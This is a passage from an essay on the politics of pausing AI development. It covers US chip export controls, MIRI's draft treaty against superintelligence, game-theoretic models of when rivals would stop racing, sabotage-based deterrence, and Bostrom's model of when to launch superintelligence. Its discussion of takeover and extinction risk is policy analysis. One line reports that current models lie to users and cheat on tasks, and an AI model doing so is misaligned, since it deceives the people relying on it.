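The table compares Poland with Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. Poland has about 37 million people and would have been in the middle tier of countries under the export controls. xAI said early in 2025 that Colossus had about 200,000 GPUs.

| | Advanced GPUs | Compared with Colossus |
|---|---|---|
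| Colossus, early 2025 | 200,000 | 100% |
| Poland, basic limit | 50,000 | 25% |
| Poland, after an agreement with Washington | 100,000 | 50% |
| One Polish company with special approval | up to 320,000 | 160% |

Under the basic limit, Poland could have imported a quarter as many chips as one American building held. India, with nearly forty times as many people, would have had the same limit because the rule set it per country, regardless of population.

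The rule was less strict than its basic limit suggests. Thirty Polish universities and hospitals could have ordered 1,700 GPUs each, 51,000 in all, without any of them counting toward the limit. These would have been useful for research and medicine, though chips spread across thirty sites are much harder to use for training one very large model. With special approval, a Polish company could have built a cluster larger than Colossus was in early 2025. Poland probably had far fewer than 50,000 advanced GPUs at the time, so the limit would have mattered only later.

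The rule would therefore have left Poland plenty of room to use AI, but Poland would have needed US permission to build large AI data centres. This resembles the difference between sharing benefits and sharing control in the scenarios above, since the United States could have granted or refused the larger allowances as it liked. Countries that had planned to build on a large scale would have lost more. The National (2025), a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, quotes a CSIS judgement that the rule would probably be a "net negative" for them.

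### Where AI computing power is now

Compute was very unevenly spread without the Diffusion Rule. In 2025 researchers at the University of Oxford, including Zoe Hawkins and Vili Lehdonvirta, found that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. The United States, China and the European Union had more than half of the most powerful ones, while Africa and South America had almost none. American and Chinese companies operated over 90% of the data centres that other organisations used for AI work, so countries often did not control the data centres on their soil.

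A second 2025 study, by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, measured computing power instead of counting countries. It attributed about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers in its data to the United States and about 15% to China. The exact shares are uncertain because the data covered only 10–20% of the world's total and Chinese companies have reasons to hide what they own. But the American share would still be by far the largest even if the study had missed half of China's machines.

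Even China, the main target of the controls, is far ahead of most countries. In 2026, 600,000 H200 chips that China had not yet let in were waiting in Hong Kong. They had about as much processing power as the Diffusion Rule's basic quotas for twelve middle-tier countries combined.

A general halt to all new AI data centres today would preserve these differences. More than 150 countries would have no AI data centre and would have to rent computing power from companies in countries that do. A halt only to the training of more powerful models would harm them less, because they could still buy chips to run existing models. The gap between countries might still be smaller than without a halt, since the countries with the most chips are also building the fastest. Most poorer countries are so far below any likely cap that they would need outside money to reach it.

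### How far behind the Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In October 2025 it had estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about three months behind the best models overall. American companies also release open-weight models, so the second figure doesn't measure how far behind China is.

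The gap may be wider on some dangerous tasks. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American ones. It found the largest differences in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more. The Commerce Department also runs the export controls, so the comparison isn't entirely independent. Both countries have released much stronger models since.

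None of these figures shows how much of the gap the controls caused. Chinese companies were already behind in 2022, and nobody can observe how they would have done with unlimited chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. But if the United States has several times as much computing power and is only seven months ahead, Chinese developers have made up for much of the shortage. They write efficient algorithms, learn from published research and from the outputs of American models, and rent or smuggle chips.

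Seven months is near the low end of the time Yudkowsky expected the first actors with AGI to have for a pivotal act. That would leave very little time to test an AI's alignment and then use that AI to stop everyone else.

A company short of chips may match a rival's best model but be unable to run it for as many customers or use as many copies of it for research. If AI systems come to do much of AI development, this shortage could widen a gap that looks small when today's best models are compared.

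### Did the controls preserve a lead or build up a rival?

The latest news supports the view that the controls work. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the Chinese company Zhipu AI had planned to release its next model in November 2026, but the new rule could delay it into 2027. Another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, abandoned a $150 million deal to lease computing power in Indonesia. Some distributors of Nvidia's chips refuse to sell to anyone who rents to Chinese companies, even below the legal limit. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* suggests that American companies could take over the chips that Chinese customers have to give up.

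Suppose China has 100 units of computing power and rents 24 of them abroad. If it lost all 24 and American companies took them over, the gap between the two countries would grow by 48 units, even with no new chips. If China also lost the 22 units it gets from smuggling, it would have 54 left. These losses are upper limits, because some rented computing is below the threshold or exempt, and Mint expects the crackdown could itself start a rush to smuggle the chips into China.

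Critics reply that the controls give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, and so help build an industry that will make American chips unnecessary. Before the controls, most Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia's chips and had little reason to help a domestic supplier improve. Now Huawei has a large protected market. If this continues, the United States will eventually lose the control over chips that made the halt possible.

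Huawei still produces far less than Nvidia. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Other estimates were much higher, partly because Huawei had stockpiled components made in Taiwan. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations projected that Huawei's output would equal about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia was improving faster. The ban on selling finished chips strengthens demand for Huawei's products, but the controls on chipmaking machines and memory are an important reason why it can't simply make more.

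The Chinese government was trying to build its own chip industry long before the 2022 export controls, so they can't have caused the whole effort. When the US offered China the H200 chip, the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying it. This suggests that selling China more chips would no longer do much to stop Huawei's rise, though it might have in 2022.

Both accounts could be correct over different periods. The controls plausibly give the United States an advantage for some years and China a more independent chip industry after that. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 will mostly care about the first effect, while someone who expects it in the 2040s has good reason to worry about the second. By then China might have its own chipmaking machines, memory and factories, and foreign export controls could no longer slow its AI development.

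The controls may also have made it harder for the two governments to agree that both should halt AI development. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November 2026 China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the new rule. The Chinese government has spent four years looking for ways around American restrictions, and it will probably suspect that any proposed limit on AI is another one.

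Delays to Chinese models also affect people outside China. Zhipu and Moonshot have let anyone download many of their models, so a university in Kenya or Peru can run one without asking the developer or paying for access. If the controls slow those companies down, such users have to wait longer for better free models, even though the controls are not aimed at them.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of MIRI describe one possible result of a policy of staying ahead, a "US National Project" in which the American government races to build advanced AI and uses it to take control of AI development worldwide. They rate the risks of losing control of the AI, of war and of a harmful lock-in as high, and the risk of misuse as low, since fewer people would have powerful systems. The chip controls are much more limited, but they would help with one of the project's first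 requirements, a lead over other countries.

Barnett and Scher prefer a worldwide halt, and they want governments to study how controls on chips could enforce one. Some of the tools already exist. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some foreign data centres to run software that verifies which chips they have and where those chips are, as CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports. The American Commerce Department can use the results in its audits. For a worldwide halt, inspectors from other countries would need the same information about data centres in the United States, which Nvidia's requirement does not cover.

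## A treaty banning superintelligence, and the reply that any freeze beats a race

Some people who used to defend pivotal acts now prefer an international ban on superintelligence. One of them had hoped that a careful group would use an aligned AGI to create fast-running computer copies of human minds, which would then build a fully trustworthy AI without attacking anyone's hardware. They now think alignment is too difficult for this plan, and that governments should agree to ban dangerous technology until people are better able to handle it. Someone else suggested keeping less consensual acts in reserve in case a ban failed. The former defender replied that by the time anyone was sure the ban had failed, it would probably be too late.

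MIRI has moved in the same direction. In 2017 it wanted a careful project to end the danger with a minimal aligned AGI. According to Barnett and Scher, it began to focus on policy and public communication in mid-2023. Yudkowsky and Soares argued in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. In November 2025 four MIRI researchers published a draft treaty to stop anyone from building one.

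The monopoly objection is weaker against a treaty than against burning GPUs, because nobody needs an AGI to enforce one. But enforcement requires inspectors, spies, control over chip supplies and, as a last resort, armed force. Incumbents already have most of these, so the objection that a halt would entrench them still applies.

### What the draft treaty limits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* limits the computation used to train an AI, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the steps of arithmetic that a chip performs. Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers who want to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must first report their code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the training on site. Developers need no permission below 10²² FLOP.

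These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by 2025. MIRI chose a cautious level because nobody can reliably predict how much computation will produce a dangerous model. The treaty's technical body could allow larger training runs for purposes such as self-driving cars and medicine, unless the United States or China objected.

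Better algorithms would weaken a limit on computation. The draft agreement cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after four years developers could use 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that would now take about 8 × 10²⁵. The treaty would therefore forbid or control research into better ways of training general AI, as well as into faster AI chips and how to make them.

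The chip rules are meant to make the training limits enforceable. Any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to perform 10²⁴. Owners would keep their chips and could use them to run existing models. Countries in the treaty could normally buy AI chips from one another, while those outside it would normally get none. A member would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing to buy the machines for making AI chips.

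The treaty has no end date, and MIRI thinks a halt might have to last decades. The conditions for lifting the halt could include years of success in alignment research and broad agreement that the methods work. MIRI adds that world leaders might also want to solve other problems first, such as unemployment and the concentration of power.

### Who leads and who can refuse

An Executive Council would run the treaty. MIRI writes that it would consist of the United States and China "initially and perhaps ultimately". The council could admit other countries, and MIRI expects that it might add those with a lot of power or some particular hold over AI development. MIRI suggests that the United States and China negotiate the limits first and that other countries join afterwards.

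Each council member could veto the technical body's decisions. If the two members agreed, they could also amend the treaty, and the change would bind everyone. Other countries could suggest amendments and attend a conference every three years. This is more unequal than the NPT, in which an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it.

The council decides by consensus, and the draft does not require a member to stand aside when it is accused. The United States or China could therefore block a surprise inspection on its own territory or a finding that it had broken the treaty. Each could still watch the other with its own spies and satellites, and both would receive everything the technical body learned. Brazil could not block an inspection or count on seeing this information. Taiwan, despite its chip factories, would not be a formal member. MIRI suggests that Taiwan declare itself bound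 by the treaty's principles, as it has done with the NPT.

MIRI defends the small council by arguing that fewer members can change the rules faster. Speed is a good reason to let a few people lower a training limit overnight when somebody discovers a more efficient method, though the director of the technical body could already do this alone for thirty days. Speed is a weaker reason to give only two countries a vote on how long the halt lasts or who may make chips, since those decisions can usually wait for a wider vote.

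The table applies the draft's rules to four countries.

| Country | What it gives up | What it keeps or gains |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The chance to extend its lead; some secrecy towards Chinese inspectors | Its existing models, more AI chips than any other country, a veto |
| China | The chance to overtake; some secrecy towards American inspectors | Its existing models and chips, a veto, easier purchases of American chips |
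| Poland | The chance to train a leading model, or to make AI chips without American and Chinese consent | Its chips, under monitoring; the right to buy more; the use of existing models |
| Malawi | Mostly future opportunities, including better AI made elsewhere | Free models that anyone can download, and no share of the regular budget to pay |

MIRI lists the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of its plan. American companies would still own the best existing models, but their lead would stop growing, and China could buy chips that it can't buy now because of export controls. China therefore has more to gain from the terms than it might seem. Poland would lose opportunities that it might never have used, along with the choice of whether to use them. Whether Malawi gains or loses depends almost entirely on what AI progress would have brought and how dangerous that progress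 would have been.

### A cap below the leaders

The draft resembles a cap, but the leading companies are already above the permitted level and could keep running the models they trained before the treaty. The treaty would work as a general halt for them, because any further training of those models could use at most 10²³ FLOP, which is too little to improve them much. A country without a leading model could reach the cap and still be behind.

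A new model trained at the limit would use less than a tenth of the computation that went into any of the 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP. It might perform better than that gap suggests, because its developers could use whatever methods were known when the treaty began. After that, the ban on algorithmic research would close one of the few ways for a country with few chips to catch up. MIRI has a strong safety reason for the ban, because the same discoveries would help a secret project. The ban would still harm latecomers, and the harm would grow the longer the treaty lasted.

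Free models narrow the gap considerably, and MIRI accepts that nobody can recall them. But a university in Malawi would depend on foreign companies for any model those companies had not released, because the draft gives members no right to use models that somebody else trained. A fairer version could require companies to offer their existing models to every member at a regulated price. The models would be running in monitored data centres anyway, so this would probably add little to the risk of superintelligence, although it could make misuse easier.

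MIRI also considered destroying all AI chips. This would treat countries more equally, and a country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to build what it needed. MIRI decided against it because monitored chips can still do useful work. That is reasonable, but the countries that have the chips would get most of the benefit, at least until others could afford them.

Verification would also be harder on some countries than on others. Suppose a Kenyan university wants to train a Swahili language model with 5 × 10²² FLOP, which would take 16 H100s about five weeks. It would have to show its code and data to the technical body and get permission from two foreign governments. An American university with the same plan would need permission from only one foreign government, and its own government would have a seat on the council.

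The treaty would limit surprise inspections to 20 per year in any one country. Inspectors could visit each data centre four times in a country that has five, but they could visit only a small fraction of those in the United States. The technical body could also give foreign inspectors less access to facilities that matter for national security, such as military data centres. The largest military powers would benefit most from these exceptions because they have the most to keep secret, and MIRI concedes that other countries might see the exceptions as unfair.

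### The reply that the race is worse

MIRI responds to complaints about the treaty's burdens by arguing that continuing to race would be much worse, because it could kill everyone, including people in countries that had no part in it. A country treated unfairly can still complain, bargain or wait for better terms, which would be impossible after extinction.

The race could also leave survivors worse off than the treaty would. The draft agreement answers the charge of authoritarianism by pointing out that, on the present course, perhaps one to ten people would control an aligned superintelligence, with very little public oversight. A government that fears control by an American and Chinese council might have even more reason to fear control by the head of one company.

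To test this reply, let p be the chance of catastrophe and v what an actor gets if there is none, with catastrophe worth zero. The actor should prefer the freeze when (1 − p) × v is larger under the freeze than under the race. A freeze may lower p, but it also delays new medicines and other benefits, which can lower v.

Suppose a weak state expects v to be 4 under the freeze and 5 under the race, and the freeze carries a 5% risk of catastrophe. The freeze is worth 0.95 × 4, or 3.8. If the race carries a 30% risk, it is worth 0.70 × 5, or 3.5, and the state should prefer the freeze. If the race carries only a 10% risk, it is worth 4.5, and the state should prefer the race. The two options are worth the same when the race carries a 24% risk.

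MIRI argues that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to make governments act, and says many experts think the risk is about that high. With the numbers above, the weak state would still prefer to race at that risk. But those numbers value a catastrophe at 0, the same as getting nothing, and extinction may be much worse than that. If the state values it at −20, the freeze is better, at 2.8 against 2.5 for the race. The choice therefore depends as much on how bad people think extinction is as on how likely they think it is.

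Whether a country prefers the freeze also depends on how it expects to do in the race. A state that expects the winner to dominate it might put v at only 3 under the race. It would then prefer the freeze even if the race carried no risk of catastrophe. A leading state that expects 10 from winning the race and 6 from the freeze should keep racing unless the risk exceeds 43%. The reply is most persuasive to countries that expect to lose, while those with the power to stop the race may be harder to convince.

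### Which freeze

Even when a freeze beats the race for everyone, countries can still disagree about its terms. The next table compares the race with two possible freezes, again with invented values. The race carries a 30% risk of catastrophe and each freeze 5%. Each cell gives v, then the value adjusted for that risk.

| | Leader | Weak state |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 10, worth 7.0 | 5, worth 3.5 |
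| Freeze on the leader's terms | 9, worth 8.55 | 4, worth 3.8 |
| Freeze with shared benefits and votes | 8, worth 7.6 | 5, worth 4.75 |

Both actors prefer either freeze to the race, but the leader does best under the first freeze and the weak state does best under the second. A defender of the first freeze can truthfully tell the weak state that it would be better off than in the race. But the weak state would also be better off under the second freeze, so this comparison gives no reason to choose the first.

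A more dangerous race means the weak state should accept worse terms. At 30% risk, it should accept any freeze that gives it a v of at least about 3.7. At 60% risk, the race is worth only 2 to it, and it should accept anything above about 2.1. The leader could then offer much harsher terms and still say that everybody benefits. Fear of extinction is a good reason to agree to a halt quickly, but it also puts weak countries in a poor position to bargain.

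Defenders of the unequal freeze can reasonably answer that a fairer one might be less safe. Suppose giving more countries a vote slows decisions and raises the risk under the second freeze from 5% to 15%. The weak state would still prefer it, since it would be worth 4.25. But the leader would now get 6.8, less than the 7.0 it expects from racing, and would refuse. In that case the unequal freeze might be the only one available. Anyone who makes this argument should be able to explain which unequal terms are necessary for safety or for the leader's consent. MIRI gives such a reason for quick control over training limits, but little reason for keeping poorer countries out of the decision to end the halt.

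### When two rivals would both stop

A country that prefers a freeze can't bring one about by itself. MIRI estimates that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up within about six months. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, uses game theory to examine when two rival states would both choose to stop.

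In the model, each state either races or pauses to make its AI as safe as possible. A state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe. It can then win safely, lose safely to its rival, or suffer a catastrophe along with everybody else. Four things affect its choice:

- how far one state is ahead of the other
- how much better it is to win than to lose
- how bad a catastrophe would be, measured against the benefit of a safe win
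- how uncertain the states are about what it takes to build superintelligence

Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations. If both states fear catastrophe enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If they fear it too little, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly level. If their fear is in between, both may prefer a joint pause but race anyway unless they trust each other. In the fourth situation, the leader pauses because it is still likely to win, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

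A simplified example shows that pausing is more attractive when the gap between winning and losing is smaller. Suppose two equal states each have a 50% chance of winning safely if both pause. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 90%, but 15% of those wins turn into catastrophes. If the winner takes everything, pausing is better only when a catastrophe is at least about twice as bad as winning is good. If the loser still gets 30% of what the winner gets, a catastrophe only has to be about 1.1 times as bad.

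A credible promise to share the benefits of superintelligence would therefore make a pause fairer and easier to keep. Uncertainty about who would win also helps, because a state is less willing to risk disaster in a race it may not be able to win. Roussel and colleagues think there is little room for a moratorium at present, but that room is growing as people become more worried. They cite polls in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. Such polls are encouraging for supporters of a treaty, but they don't show what a president would do if a rival seemed about to win.

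Roussel and colleagues estimate the 15% from surveys with widely varying answers. Their model also has only two players, so it can help explain why Washington and Beijing might stop, but it leaves out any choices the rest of the world could make. A pause that is stable between the two could have almost any terms for everyone else.

### The objection that a pause would backfire

In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely. Her first reason was that researchers learn to align AI by testing it and correcting what goes wrong. During a pause they could test their ideas only on existing models. She pointed to the years before 2020, when alignment researchers had no general AI to study and, in her view, produced mostly theories that turned out to be of little use.

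Under MIRI's treaty, researchers could study much better models than those of 2020 or GPT-4, which Belrose had in mind, but they could still learn only a limited amount about future systems from them. MIRI replies that companies still can't stop today's models from lying to users or cheating on tasks, so there is plenty to work on before anyone needs a more dangerous system. Belrose also expected safety researchers to need government approval, which would slow them down. This could easily happen under the draft treaty, because many discoveries that make an AI more reliable also make it more capable.

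Her second reason was that chips would keep improving. The computing power that a given sum buys had doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, it would be 16 times greater after a ten-year pause and 256 times greater after twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could train much more powerful models, and one or a few AIs might leap ahead of everything else before people could correct their mistakes.

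MIRI's draft addresses much of this by restricting research into better chips and letting the council limit how many chips companies make. But factories could keep making today's chips, and the country that bought the most, probably the United States, would be furthest ahead when the treaty ended. A careful treaty would need rules for lifting the halt, such as raising the training limit in small steps and giving countries with few chips time to catch up. The draft doesn't specify most of these rules.

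Belrose also expected any realistic pause to leave out important countries. Less careful researchers would move to those countries or work in secret, and governments outside the pause would use it to get ahead. This is a strong objection to a pause by the United States and its allies. It is weaker against a treaty that includes China and cuts off chips to countries outside it, but she doubted that governments would ever agree to one. MIRI concedes that the political will does not yet exist, and hopes that a frightening accident or growing public concern could create it.

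Finally, she feared that even if governments did agree to a pause, the global authority needed to enforce it would make permanent worldwide tyranny much more likely. Others have added that such an authority would have to be more stable than any state in history, and that the powers it used to find secret AI projects could also help it find dissidents. In the weak state's calculation, this danger adds to the risk of the freeze. If tyranny raises that risk from 5% to 20%, the freeze is worth 3.2 instead of 3.8, and the state should prefer it only if the race carries a risk above 36%.

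The draft agreement is designed to keep surveillance narrow. Inspectors would watch large groups of chips and perhaps tens of thousands of researchers, whom they could interview and whose jobs they could track. MIRI argues that the ban on research would make wider surveillance unnecessary. If algorithms kept improving, people could eventually train dangerous AI on home computers, and governments would have to monitor those computers or give up the halt. This is a good argument, but it also means that if some research continued despite the ban, the enforcers would be under pressure to watch many more people.

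MIRI's main answer is that the few owners of an aligned superintelligence would threaten freedom more than a treaty would. But MIRI also thinks developers are not on track to align a superintelligence before they build one. If that is right, the most likely result of the race is extinction, and human dictatorship is a smaller danger. Comparing strategies, Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a harmful lock-in as medium both for an international halt and for a world where governments regulate AI lightly, as they do now. Their case for a halt rests on its lower risks of losing control, misuse and war, so people who mainly fear tyranny have less reason to accept it.

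### Threats of sabotage in place of a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe how rivals might restrain each other without a treaty. If one state seems about to gain control of the world through AI, others could spy on the project, attack its computers or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centres. A government that expects this has less reason to try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

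The arrangement gives a veto to any state that can carry out the threat. China and the United States could each stop the other's projects, and Russia might be able to stop either country's. This would protect the major powers against a monopoly by one of them. Kenya and Peru, for example, would have no veto, because neither could credibly threaten a guarded data centre in Texas. Smaller countries might still benefit if the threats kept the peace, but they could not insist on a share of the technology or a say in which projects were too dangerous.

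Threats of sabotage would also stop less AI development than a treaty would. The major powers could continue to improve their AI as long as no rival felt threatened enough to attack, so their lead over everyone else could grow. Barnett and Scher point out that the balance is delicate, because security would have to be good enough to keep criminals from stealing the models but poor enough for rival governments to see inside and cause damage. They rate the risk of war as high under this arrangement and low under a halt. These ratings are their own judgement, though, and a halt enforced by bombing could also lead to war.

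MIRI's treaty relies on similar threats as a last resort. Abecassis, one of the four researchers who wrote it, describes it as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common danger. Any member with credible evidence that a project was trying to build superintelligence could attack that project, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Malawi would have the same right as the United States, but in practice only a few countries could use it, and hardly any could use it against the United States or China.

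The treaty would still give weak states some protection they would lack if sabotage were the only restraint. An attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop. It could not use the attack to seize territory or overthrow a government, and the council would review whether the attack had been necessary. But if the United States or China were the attacker, it would have a veto on the council. Giving even a few seats to countries without large armies would make the review more credible, provided the attacker could not vote on its own case.

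## Who bears the cost of waiting and who bears the cost of going ahead

MIRI expects its proposed halt might have to last for decades. Many people alive at the start would die before it ended, some of them from diseases that a safe superintelligence might have cured. Going ahead would put everyone at risk of a catastrophe, including young and healthy people who could have waited. A comparison of a freeze with a race leaves out these differences between people if it gives each country a single value for each outcome.

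Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) weighs these costs in detail. Bostrom, a philosopher who has warned for over twenty years that AI could cause human extinction, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. He points out that about 170,000 people already die every day.

Bostrom's analysis has two important limits. It counts only the interests of people now alive, so it gives no weight to the later generations that extinction would prevent. It also assumes that success would give everyone a very long life. Bostrom acknowledges the first limit and adds that his results do not by themselves support any particular policy.

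### Forty years against 1,400

Suppose people have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, Bostrom assumes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07%. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If launching the AI has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

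This holds for any x below about 97%. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would fall to 33%.

Most researchers' estimates of the danger are far below 97%. Roussel and colleagues report that median forecasts of extinction are often around 5%, and that between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. If they cared only about the life expectancy of people now alive, and had to choose between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, nearly all of them should choose to launch. But few opponents of the race want a permanent ban. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, as Bostrom notes, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

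The threshold also depends on averaging. In a footnote, Bostrom lets x stand for the share of humanity that dies instead of the chance that everyone dies. One reader pointed out that the model would then justify killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would rise slightly, from 40 years to 42. Almost everyone would find this monstrous, so whether a launch is justified must also depend on who lives and who dies, not only on average life expectancy.

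### How long to wait

People can also launch later, when the AI is safer. In Bostrom's second model, a launch today has a risk p₀ of catastrophe, and safety research reduces this risk by a constant proportion each year. Meanwhile people keep dying at a yearly rate m₀ of 1 in 40, which falls to m₁, or 1 in 1,400, after a successful launch. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the fall in AI risk outweighs the chance of dying in the meantime. The best time to launch, in years from now, is

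t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where r is the continuous rate at which the AI risk falls. If the result is zero or less, an immediate launch is best.

For example, if the risk is 20% today and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about eight months. Someone who values each year of life 3% less for every year it lies in the future should wait longer, because the centuries after a successful launch matter less to them. The next table gives the best delays with this 3% discount, from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

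| Yearly fall in AI risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Never launch | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 29 years | 76 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 2.6 years | 11 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7.5 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

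Long waits make sense when the danger is high and safety improves slowly. If safety improves fast, a few years are enough. If it barely improves, waiting achieves little, though the best choice may then be never to launch.

The model probably overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. It uses a yearly death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5%, but the actual 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, less than 1% of the world's population. Most people with 40 years left will die towards the end of that time, whereas the model applies the same death rate from the start. With a more realistic death rate, the best delay in the 20% example would be several years instead of eight months.

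### Why the old and the young should choose differently

An average also hides large differences in how long people can wait. Suppose an older person has a constant 1 in 10 risk of death each year and a younger person has a constant 1 in 60 risk. At a constant yearly risk h, the chance of dying within five years is 1 − e^(−5h), so the older person has a 39% chance of dying during a five-year wait and the younger person has an 8% chance.

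Waiting also makes the launch safer. If the AI risk falls by 10% a year, a five-year wait reduces it from 20% to about 12%, or from 50% to about 30%. The table shows each person's chance of being alive after the launch.

| | Launch now | Launch in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Older person, 20% risk today | 80% | 53% |
| Younger person, 20% risk today | 80% | 81% |
| Older person, 50% risk today | 50% | 43% |
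| Younger person, 50% risk today | 50% | 65% |

At a 20% risk, the wait makes almost no difference to the younger person but is very bad for the older one. At 50%, the younger person gains a lot from it, while the older one still loses. Without discounting, the formula above gives a best delay at 50% risk of about four months for the older person and almost 13 years for the younger.

Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. The old and the sick may not live to see a later launch, and the poor have less to lose and more to gain. In the example where success gives people 60 years instead of 40, someone whose life would be no better should accept a risk of up to 33%, and someone whose life would also become twice as good should accept up to 67%.

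People in poor countries have less time to wait, on average, than people in the richest countries. Bostrom points out that life expectancy at birth can be over 25 years lower in poor countries. The gap in average remaining years is smaller because poor countries have younger populations.

### Giving priority to the worse off

Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this view favours launching sooner, because it gives more weight to people with the least to lose and the least time to wait. In the 50% example, the two people's chances of survival add up to 108 points with the five-year wait and 100 with launching now. If the older person's chances count slightly more than twice as much as the younger's, launching now has the higher total.

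The old have fewer years left but have already had more, so whether they are worse off depends on how one measures. Bostrom rejects counting only the years someone has already had. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a treatment that would let one of them live to 50 instead. He thinks it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just for having lived less so far.

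He also considers the view that a life is complete at about seventy and later years add little. This would favour a much longer wait, since the old would lose little by dying and the young could lose decades in a catastrophe. He thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

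That is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but it doesn't show that their claim is as strong as a child's. Someone can value an 85-year-old's next decade highly and still think it worse for a child to die at ten. Bostrom is unsure what measuring people's whole lifespans implies for poor countries, because so many of the shortest lives there are those of infants.

### Whether the poor would get the medicine

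The argument that an early launch would help the poor depends on the poor receiving its benefits. Bostrom mentions that a leading country's citizens might gain more than others but treats this as a separate subject, although it makes a large difference to his result. Suppose someone with 40 years left has only a 10% chance of getting the 1,400-year treatment after a successful launch, and would otherwise still live those 40 years. That person should accept a risk of up to 77%. At a 1% chance of treatment, the limit falls to 25%, and with no chance of treatment, it is zero.

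Delays in getting treatment matter too. Effective combinations of HIV drugs became standard in rich countries in the late 1990s, but most patients in Africa waited about a decade or more. If the new medicine reached a poor country 20 years late, a person there with a 1 in 40 yearly risk of death would have a 39% chance of dying before it arrived. The catastrophe, if it came, would kill people in that country at the same time as everyone else.

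The calculations also treat death as the worst outcome. Several readers objected that an AI could obey a few powerful people, who might use it to hold everyone else in permanent servitude. The poor have the least protection against this. Someone who expects a badly managed launch to lead to such servitude should accept much less risk than the model allows. Others replied that the powerful would have little economic reason to enslave people if machines did all the work. But the powerful could still mistreat people out of cruelty or a wish to dominate.

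### Consent and later generations

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström says readers of Bostrom's analysis will conclude that society should hurry. He accuses Bostrom of wanting this effect while still being able to say that he only worked out what one moral view implies. He also faults Bostrom for publishing this analysis first and leaving future generations for later work, because a misaligned AI might kill everyone before that work is done.

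Häggström also doubts that people want what the model assumes. He expects that most ordinary people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000, and would find the question absurd. He is 58, so the model gives him more reason to hurry than it gives most people, yet he finds the acceleration of AI abhorrent.

He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. The omission is serious because Bostrom's argument rests heavily on the interests of the old, the sick and the poor, and nobody has asked them. But consent is also a problem for a freeze, because a healthy majority could vote to wait twenty years and a dying minority would have no way to refuse.

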